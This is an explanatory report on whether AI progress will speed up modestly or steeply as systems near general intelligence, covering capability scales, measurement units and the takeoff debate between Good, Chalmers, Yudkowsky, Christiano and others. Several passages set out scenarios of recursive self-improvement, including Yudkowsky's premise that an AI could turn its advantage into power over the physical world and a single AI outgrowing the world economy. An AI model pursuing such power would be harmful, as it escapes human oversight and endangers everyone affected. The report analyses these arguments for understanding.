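# From weak to strong AI: will progress speed up modestly or steeply near general intelligence?

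## What weak and strong AI mean, and what counts as acceleration

Weak artificial intelligence (AI) does some intellectual tasks well but cannot replace a skilled person across all of them. Examples include a chess program and a chatbot that writes good computer code but could not take over a programmer's whole job. Strong AI can do any intellectual work a person can. Superintelligence is AI far more able than the best people, or than whole organisations of them, at nearly all intellectual work. AI has been moving from weak towards strong, and researchers disagree about what will happen to the pace of progress as systems approach human ability in all intellectual work.

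One view is that the pace will rise only modestly, because research needs computing power, energy and slow experiments as well as thought, and because new ideas get harder to find. The other is that AI will take over AI research, each improvement will help produce the next, and progress will speed up steeply. Here "modest" means up to about three times the recent yearly pace of AI progress, "steep" means ten times or more, and "intermediate" means anything in between.

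The answer mostly affects how much time people would have to respond. Writers on the subject call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". The wiki of LessWrong, an internet forum that has hosted much of this debate, distinguishes a soft takeoff, over years or decades, from a hard one, over minutes, days or months. In ten years, a legislature can pass a law, find that it does not work and amend it, and developers can study several generations of systems, each somewhat more able than the last. In three months, people would have to rely on the safeguards they already had, which is roughly why the wiki entry treats a hard takeoff as more precarious.

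### Senses of "strong AI"

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things, and so has a mind instead of merely helping people to study minds. In this sense, a machine could outperform every living person and still not count as strong AI if it understood nothing. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems, sets Searle's sense aside because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness. Another reason to set it aside when asking about the pace of progress is that a system that finds a better training algorithm speeds up AI research whether or not it understands what it found.

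The other common use of "strong AI" is about ability, and means roughly the same as artificial general intelligence (AGI). This report uses that meaning, though definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's charter ties it to "most economically valuable work", while Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists, had in mind the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes three levels: a weak AGI that performs tasks at average human level, a partial AGI that is expert at most tasks but has limited autonomy, and a full AGI that does roughly all human intellectual work on its own at expert level or better. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" could refer to any of these. Some writers use "strong AI" to mean superintelligence.

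Weak-to-strong generalization, a training method in which a less able model supervises a more able one, is unrelated to the range described here.

### Boxes, levels and a continuum

The oldest way to divide the range from weak to strong AI is into narrow AI, which handles one task or a few, and general AI, which handles nearly everything. This division worked tolerably when the leading systems were programs like AlphaGo, which played only the board game Go, but it fits large language models poorly because they will attempt almost any task in words and do many of them unreliably.

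Morris and colleagues grade depth and breadth separately. Depth has five levels above "no AI", each defined by how the system compares with people, and breadth is either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
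| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Above the first level, systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question, so only literate adults count when judging a system's English prose. To count as general, a system must also be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't need a body. A system that could do the job has reached the level even if nobody has put it to work, or the law prevents them from doing so. The levels therefore mark when an ability arrives, which may be well before it has effects.

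The breadth column still has only two categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed replacing them with five levels of generality, based on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, records their objection that generality comes in degrees. Google DeepMind itself has since added a finer-grained approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which starts from a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

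Forecasters need a blunter definition, because a forecast has to prove right or wrong on a particular day. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony's (2020) question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* requires one unified system to pass four tests. It must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which a judge tries to tell machine from human) at the standard needed to win the Loebner Silver Prize. It must also score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas (sentences with pronouns that can only be resolved with common sense), match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, and learn to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The requirements of a harder question, which drops "weakly", include assembling a model car and scoring highly on broad question-answering and programming tests. According to Manifold Markets' *When will the first general AI system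 be devised*, a copy of that harder question on a betting site, it can be settled by a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

Tests of this kind have clear pass conditions, but they may not measure generality. The commentary *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* points out that someone could tune a model such as GPT-5 on the mathematics questions, the Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The result would be a single system, as the rules require, but no more general than before. Progress on the tests has also been uneven. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) credits GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, three different models released over about five years, and lists only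 the Atari game as outstanding. It is a weak source, since it is an aggregator's summary of a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick.

Another option is to list the things an educated person can do and calculate the percentage that the AI can do too. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for mental abilities instead of jobs. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in reading and writing and in mathematics, but zero in storing new long-term memories.

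That zero shows a weakness in the scoring. Because the ten abilities have equal weight, a system could score 90% and still be unable to retain anything it learned on the job, which would make it a poor researcher on any long project. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for grading definitions of AGI, gives this one credit for fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones after seeing a model's results. It also notes that the definition leaves out autonomous action. That omission may be harmless for most purposes, but autonomy is a large part of what matters for AI research.

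The most abstract scheme has no boxes or levels at all. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, treat intelligence as a continuum and borrow a formal measure for it, the Legg-Hutter score. It is the agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle describe:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

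Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ runs over all computable environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but neither AIXI nor the score itself is computable. The formula gives a reason to think of intelligence as a matter of degree, and the authors then describe two points on the scale in words.

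Their AGI is about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI (artificial superintelligence) is far more capable. It would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on one problem, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. These imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise the human standard would rise as people got better tools, and in the limit the experts could build an ASI to solve the problem for them. A system that was only expert at everything would fall between their AGI and their ASI. So would strong AI as defined here, since "any intellectual work a person can do" is a higher bar than the median. This difference matters when comparing estimates of takeoff, because the distance to ASI is longer from the median person than from the expert.

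### How time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index work

Two further scales rest on measurement, and most evidence about the recent pace uses one or the other.

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reports a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The testers time skilled people on a collection of tasks, largely in software. They then let the model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

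$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

In this equation, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks lengthen, and $h$ is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of four hours and, for simplicity, a $\beta$ of 1 would complete about 73% of two-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. It would be 80% reliable on tasks of about an hour and a half. These hours measure how long a person would take, and the model itself may finish in minutes or run for days.

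The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, answers a different difficulty. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, is useful for a year or two and then the best models get nearly everything right. No single benchmark reaches from the models of 2023 to those of 2026. But many models have taken several benchmarks, and these overlaps allow a statistician to join the benchmarks into one long ruler, which Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching. Each model $m$ gets an ability $c_m$, each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $d_b$ and a slope $a_b$, and the fit looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once:

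$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(c_m-d_b)}}$$

Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the result, so the size of an ECI point and the location of zero are conventions. METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of human working time as difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as ability. METR therefore measures a model's ability by the number of doublings needed to get from one minute to its horizon, rather than by the horizon in hours.

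### Where current systems stand

People have disagreed about this since chatbots became good. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models already were AGI, because they could discuss almost anything and learn a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth without reliability was not enough, and put the same models at the lowest level of general AI on their scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the systems of about 2024 were still at that level. Both ratings, like GPT-5's score of 57%, predate the models of 2026.

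The liveliest recent dispute concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that OpenAI announced the AGI era on the strength of a 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and aims players must work out by experiment, without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured that score by running the model with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With the plain software that ARC Prize uses for everyone, the model scored 62.7%.

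In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public, and in the more favourable set-up Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model a "meaningful step change". The foundation did not call Astra AGI because its definition requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. Astra met the efficiency condition within the games, but they cannot show whether it would do so for every skill a human can acquire.

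ARC Prize seems to be right about this, and the point applies to today's systems in general. Genewein and colleagues list things AI had done by 2026, such as converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also name continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as things that today's models still do poorly. Most skilled professions require people to learn on the job and keep to a plan. By the definition used here, current systems are therefore still weak AI, even though they outperform most professionals at much of their work.

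The Astra release also shows how much measured progress depends on the test. With the plain software, Astra scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. But TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the same as its predecessor. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index the next day.

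### Why acceleration needs a unit

Acceleration is a rise in the yearly rate of progress, so measuring it requires choosing a quantity to track. One such quantity is a model's time horizon, which might start at one hour and double every four months.

| | Horizon | Hours gained that year | Doublings that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | | |
| After 1 year | 8 hours | 7 | 3 |
| After 2 years | 64 hours | 56 | 3 |
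| After 3 years | 512 hours | 448 | 3 |

This curve rises steeply when plotted in hours, with each year's gain eight times the last. It is a straight line when plotted in doublings, because the number of doublings per year has not changed in three years. Both descriptions are correct, so two people can agree on every fact in the chart and still differ on whether progress is accelerating.

For quantities that grow by multiplication, doublings per year are the better default measure, and for ECI the natural unit is points per year. If we measured absolute increases in the multiplying quantities instead, every exponential trend would count as acceleration by definition. Doublings per year set a demanding standard, since progress in the example would become steep only if the horizon doubled about every twelve days.

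Measuring progress in hours rather than doublings still has some merit, because a steady pace of doublings can have very uneven effects. Going from half-hour tasks to hour-long ones changes little in an office, while going from month-long tasks to two-month ones might let an AI carry a research project from start to finish. This is a reason to keep the effects separate from the pace, and I would not expect any single unit to capture both.

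Percentages also mislead because they stop at 100. If a model's ability rises by two units a year, starting four units below a benchmark's difficulty, the ECI formula with a slope of 1 gives yearly scores of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Somebody watching only this benchmark would see a breakthrough in the middle years and stagnation afterwards, even though ability rose at the same pace throughout.

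Whether acceleration counts as steep also depends on how many sources of progress the unit of measurement includes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware yields about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give growth in "effective compute" of 11.25 times a year, which they round down to 10. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, while hardware and spending carried on as before, ten years of algorithmic progress would happen in one. That is steep acceleration by definition when measured in algorithms alone, but effective compute would grow by about five orders of magnitude a year instead of one, a fivefold rise in pace that counts as only intermediate.

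Takeoff has a version of the same problem, since its length depends on where one sets its start and end. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a capability scale that approaches a ceiling of 1, puts AGI at 0.50 and superintelligence at 0.80, and dates each from when capability first reaches its mark. Without self-improvement, superintelligence takes four times as long to reach as AGI. The model's baseline has AGI arriving 24 years after 2026, so superintelligence would arrive 96 years after 2026, or 72 years after AGI. A lower mark for superintelligence would shorten that gap without any change in the technology.

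### The feedback loop and three shapes of progress

The case for steep acceleration rests on a feedback loop. People use AI to do AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI does more research, does it faster, or runs in more copies. Ordinary technologies have such loops too (engineers design computer chips on computers), and most have not led to runaway progress. Steep acceleration depends on whether each round of improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of the research slows it down.

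Progress can take three shapes, depending on how that contest goes. Under steady progress, the yearly rate stays the same. In a one-off jump, the rate rises, say because AI tools make researchers three times as productive, and then stays at its new level. In self-sustaining acceleration, the rate keeps rising without any growth in the number of human researchers or in computing hardware. This condition excludes speedups that come from adding resources, such as a laboratory doubling its pace by doubling its chips. Self-sustaining acceleration driven by better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips, is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

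Steady progress can still be fast. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, it grows ten-billion-fold in a decade. Genewein and colleagues also consider a more cautious case, in which the cost of running a given AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would then need about $250,000 of computing in six years. That would transform many industries without any acceleration.

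To compare the shapes, suppose some measure of AI ability doubles in the first twelve months. Under steady progress, every later doubling also takes twelve months. In the one-off jump, later doublings take four months each. In the self-sustaining case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table gives the month in which each doubling ends.

| Doubling | Steady | One-off jump | Self-sustaining |
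|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| 3rd | 36 | 20 | 21 |
| 4th | 48 | 24 | 22.5 |
| 5th | 60 | 28 | 23.25 |
| 10th | 120 | 48 | just under 24 |

In the last column, the doublings get closer and closer together, and mathematically there are infinitely many before month 24. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the point where it becomes infinite a singularity. No physical system grows infinitely. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to lower the growth rate well before that point, making the curve S-shaped, but they add that nobody knows where on the curve this slowdown would begin for AI research.

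The size of an acceleration is separate from its shape. A one-off jump could be steep, multiplying the pace by ten and then going no further, while a self-sustaining process could build so gradually that it stayed modest for years. The early record is a poor guide to which of them is under way. In the example, the one-off jump is level with or ahead of the self-sustaining case for the first 21 months, and the self-sustaining case clearly pulls ahead only weeks before month 24.

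## Arguments from reasoning about self-improvement

For half a century, people who argued about whether AI would speed up its own development had no such AI to study, so they reasoned from general premises about intelligence, research and competition. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that a good enough AI could help design a better one, but they disagree about what follows from that.

### Good, Chalmers and a missing quantity

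The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the classic argument twice. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage. The better-known version comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper often dated 1965:

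1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The third statement follows from the first two, but the fourth doesn't follow from the third, because Good never specified how much better each machine would be than its designer. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, that machine designs one 5% better than itself, and each later improvement is half the previous one. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first.

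The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for machines at human level, "AI+" for machines above it and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
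4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Defeaters include a global disaster or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers argued that AI would lead to AI+ because people will probably reach human level by a method they can keep improving, as with most engineering. He based the step from AI+ to AI++ on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. A 10% gain would then lead to another 10% gain, and after 25 generations the machines would be about eleven times as intelligent as the first.

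This repairs Good's argument by assuming the quantity Good left out. By "soon," Chalmers meant within decades, so his premises could all be true even if each generation of machines took years to build the next. He gives a reason to expect superintelligence eventually, but his conclusion is compatible with either modest or steep acceleration.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that no one has justified the assumption of sustained growth. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, one task that is hard to improve can hold up all the others, physical resources run out, and performance tends to rise more slowly than the hardware behind it. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary hypothesis needs unusually strong evidence, and he finds that Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom don't supply it.

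Thorstad is right about the burden of proof for an intelligence explosion that continues until machines are vastly smarter than people. His reasons are weaker against a short burst of rapid progress. Diminishing returns slow growth, but we can't infer from their existence when they will start to dominate. If AI made ten years of progress in one year and then stalled for good, the acceleration would have been steep even though Thorstad was right.

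### Yudkowsky on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined the return on cognitive reinvestment. This is how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to develop better algorithms or obtain more hardware. He introduced the idea with the example of a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called $k$. The reaction grows if $k$ is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

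For AI, we can let $k$ be the size of each gain relative to the one before. If $k$ stays constant and the first gain is one unit, the total after $n$ gains is

$$1+k+k^2+\dots+k^{n-1}$$

When $k$ is below 1, this total approaches $1/(1-k)$, which is 2 for a $k$ of 0.5 and 10 for a $k$ of 0.9. When $k$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A real $k$ would change as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky also warns that he doesn't mean the pile as an argument by analogy.

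Yudkowsky describes three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", $k$ is well below 1, because most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance. An AI that invests $w$ units of work in itself gets back only $\log(w)$. If $w$ is a million, the first round returns about 13.8, and reinvesting that adds about 0.00001 to the next round's return. In the "intelligence combustion", $k$ is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate as it takes over more of the world's intellectual work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", $k$ is far above 1 and each round is short.

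Yudkowsky expects the explosion. His position depends on four premises:

1. An AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
2. It can make large gains with hardware it already has or can rent quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.
3. It can go on reinvesting these gains until it is far better than people at solving problems.
4. It can turn that advantage into power over the physical world, for example by designing molecular machines.

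He supports the first by pointing out that people do computer science with brains that evolved largely for outwitting other people, so intelligence well above ours should be possible. He adds that there is no known reason why building minds would become sharply harder just past the human level. He supports the third by noting that the people who invented farming, science and computers could never use the gains to make their own brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could.

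Yudkowsky's simplest illustration is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and then the researchers themselves start running on the computers. The next doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, but he thinks faster researchers must speed up progress to some degree.

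The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Yudkowsky that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the researchers got better, which would leave Moore's law on schedule. Yudkowsky objected that this would be a remarkable coincidence. It would be if the schedule had to stay exactly the same, but a modest speed-up only requires the growing difficulty to cancel most of the gain.

Yudkowsky also predicted that a self-improving mind without outside help would either get stuck, like every AI in 2013, or break through into rapid growth, with few minds in between. But AI researchers use AI tools while still doing much of the thinking themselves, and the machines' share of the work can rise gradually. A system that would get stuck if left alone may still make human researchers considerably faster.

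### The threshold argument

A separate reason to expect abrupt progress comes from programming, where an almost complete algorithm often doesn't work at all. A sorting program with one step missing may crash or return the list unchanged instead of sorting 99% of it. *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (niplav, 2024) applies this to self-improvement, arguing that a 99%-finished algorithm usually gives less than 1% of the benefit. If self-improvement needs an algorithm of this kind, researchers may go from having no self-improving system to having a capable one, without a long period of mediocre self-improvers in between.

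One objection comes from machine learning, where neural networks learn by small adjustments and a half-trained network usually still works, but less well than the finished one. niplav acknowledges this intuition and doesn't claim to have refuted it. niplav also gives an 80% probability that the best possible algorithms for thinking are vastly better than human ones, but only 40% that AI systems could move towards that ceiling within days.

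Even if there is a threshold, crossing it might produce only a single jump in ability, when the missing piece is added and the system starts to work. Whether another jump follows depends on the returns to further work, which the threshold argument doesn't cover.

### Four arguments for a modest rise

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, on a blog they shared, whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the world, which Yudkowsky called "foom". Hanson thought it could not, and Tomasik quotes his explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and had found that getting many details right mattered far more. He also argued that learning consists of hundreds of separate skills, and that a small team could hardly excel at all of them.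 He concluded that no master insight would carry one project far ahead of everyone else.

In a later exchange, Yudkowsky offered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as a single idea that mattered a great deal. That is a fair counterexample, although developers also needed years of detailed work and enormous amounts of data and computing to turn the first transformers into current models. A more basic problem with using Hanson's argument to predict modest progress is that it addresses where gains come from, not how fast they come. If AI systems could find and test small improvements a hundred times as fast as people, progress would be steep even without a master insight.

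J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, argued that an AI that improved itself into a world superpower would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources, factories and machines. He thought it would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needs, as ambitious people do, and so grow along with the economy instead of leaving it behind. Tomasik finds this one of the more convincing arguments against foom, but he mentions that an AI, unlike an ambitious person, can copy itself across the internet and might devise a strategy that nobody has thought of.

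Yudkowsky answers that trade makes sense only while returns are moderate. If a discovery would let its owner overtake everyone within seconds, the owner would gain more by using it than by selling it. That seems correct, but it assumes the high returns that are in dispute. Even if Hall's argument succeeds, it only rules out a single AI pulling ahead of the rest. Millions of AI systems that trade and share improvements could still accelerate steeply together.

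Tomasik's own argument is that even a theoretically optimal algorithm is limited by the computing power available to run it. AIXI, the ideal agent from the formal theory of intelligence, has a computable version called AIXI*tl*, but most AI researchers consider it useless in practice because it requires an astronomical amount of computation. A real system therefore needs lots of hardware, clever approximations or both, and Tomasik concludes that this implies slower progress. A friend persuaded him in 2014 by pointing out how severely computing power limits human-level minds, though he still wouldn't rule out a hard takeoff.

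Every quantity of hardware surely has some best possible algorithm, but the conclusion follows only if today's algorithms are close to it. If they are, a fixed stock of chips allows only modest gains. If they are a million times less efficient than they could be, the same chips leave room for about twenty doublings of efficiency. AIXI shows that a limit exists, but not how far away it is.

François Chollet, who later devised the ARC tests, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that intelligence is always fitted to particular problems and surroundings. Most of what people can do depends on books, tools, institutions and other people, and improving one brain leaves these unchanged. Scientists already use science to improve their own tools, yet he thinks scientific progress is roughly steady even though the effort put into it grows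 exponentially. He therefore expects AI to become part of a process that already improves itself without exploding.

Chollet's argument is persuasive for an isolated genius machine, but an AI researcher would have read most of what civilisation has written down, and its developers could run a hundred thousand copies that exchange results. That is closer to adding a scientific community than to improving one brain. His argument applies better to constraints that such a community couldn't remove by itself, such as the need to build laboratories and wait for experiments to finish.

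### Christiano's middle position

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took over from Hanson as the leading gradualist. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of a technology than the full version, so somebody usually builds the worse version first.
2. AI developers will be trying hard to make their systems useful, and will put the worse versions to work.
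3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would itself transform the world.
4. AI that is only passable at improving itself will come before AI that excels at it.
5. So progress will speed up continuously, and the world will already be changing very fast when the most powerful systems arrive.

He applies the same reasoning to spending on training. If it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train an AI that could merely transform the world.

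Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. He expects years, not months or decades, to pass between AI that pushes economic growth to 50% a year and AI that pushes it to 100%. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, he still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

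Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, about six times the recent 3% or so. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares his test with Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom would therefore class a takeoff of a few years as moderate, though Christiano would call it slow.

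Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he could accept most of the premises without accepting the conclusion. A nearly critical nuclear pile did precede the first critical one, but only by an hour. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. In a feedback process, a tiny, continuous change in the input can completely change the output, as when a pile's neutron multiplication factor $k$ goes from 0.999 to 1.001. He argued that mediocre self-improvers may therefore well come before great ones, but that the gap could as easily be five days as five years.

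Yudkowsky also rejected the test itself. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely affects output, because trials and approvals take up most of the time. He therefore expects the economy to stay close to its old trend until an AI is powerful enough to bypass such obstacles, and then to depart from it abruptly.

Yudkowsky is right that the order of two events doesn't determine the time between them. But Christiano has a commercial reason to expect that time to be long. When developers can sell every partial improvement, they have strong reasons to look for useful systems just short of the best, and to keep looking until they have filled most of the gaps in capability. There was no comparable market for nearly critical nuclear piles. These incentives make a long run-up more likely but don't guarantee one, which fits the one-in-three chance Christiano gives to being wrong.

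Yudkowsky's objection to using economic output as a measure is also sound. Laws and habits affect how quickly companies adopt AI, so output can lag well behind AI capabilities. A world may therefore fail Christiano's test even though AI improved smoothly, because companies were slow to use it.

### A continuous rise can be steep

Much of the confusion in these exchanges comes from taking "continuous" to mean "modest". *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about researcher Tom Davidson's model of gradual takeoff, compares the situation to Mount Everest. Each point on the mountain's face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the face is still too steep to ski down safely.

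*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses arithmetic to support the claim in its title. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table also assumes that human output starts at 100 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
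| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.5 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.5 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, and first doubles within a single year after that, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. Yet AI's share of output rises from about 1% to three quarters in five years, without any discontinuity. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people, and the takeoff would count as fast.

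Hanson, an economist, argued that progress would come from many small improvements. He disputed that one project would break away from the rest, but he never claimed that overall growth would stay slow. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year. At 3% growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Progress can also jump and still speed up only modestly. If the time horizon of the best models normally doubles three times a year, and one sudden discovery adds a fourth doubling, the graph shows a jump, but progress that year is only a third faster than usual.

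### The size of the returns

Whether the rise is modest or steep depends on how large each gain is compared with the last, and on how long each round takes. The first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the length of a round matters. Its $k$ was 1.0006, and it doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that arrive late. Had $k$ been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison for AI, using investments. With constant reinvestment, a return of 0.1% an hour multiplies money more than 6,000-fold in a year, which beats an investment that returns 100-fold in a year. An AI's rounds could be short if it improves by rewriting code, but would be long if it needs new chip factories.

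A single example can't settle how large the gains from self-improvement would be. In chess, exponential increases in computing power produce only a steady rise in playing strength, which suggests that self-improvement would fizzle out. But Yudkowsky also cites a later program, Deep Rybka 3, that was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power. That suggests large gains from better algorithms. He concludes that there is no single law of returns, and asks each side to specify the curve of returns it expects and the observations that would refute it.

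Nobody in these debates derived such a curve from premises. Yudkowsky left it as an open problem, and Christiano's argument about intermediate systems works with almost any curve. A small difference in $k$ could decide whether growth levels off. If $k$ is 0.9, the total levels off at ten times the initial gain, while if $k$ is 1.1, it passes that level with the eighth gain and keeps growing.

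## Physical and resource limits on AI progress

How fast AI can improve itself depends partly on things that thought alone can't supply, such as chips, electricity, and answers to questions that require experiments. Some limits on these are ultimate, meaning that they follow from the laws of physics and apply to any machine that could be built. Others are present limits, which follow from what people have built so far and can be relaxed with time and money. An ultimate limit affects the pace of progress only if AI is close to it. The effect of a present limit depends both on how close AI is to it and on how fast people can relax it.

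### Energy and the speed of light

The best-known ultimate limit is the energy cost of erasing information. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

$$E_{\min}=k_B T\ln 2$$

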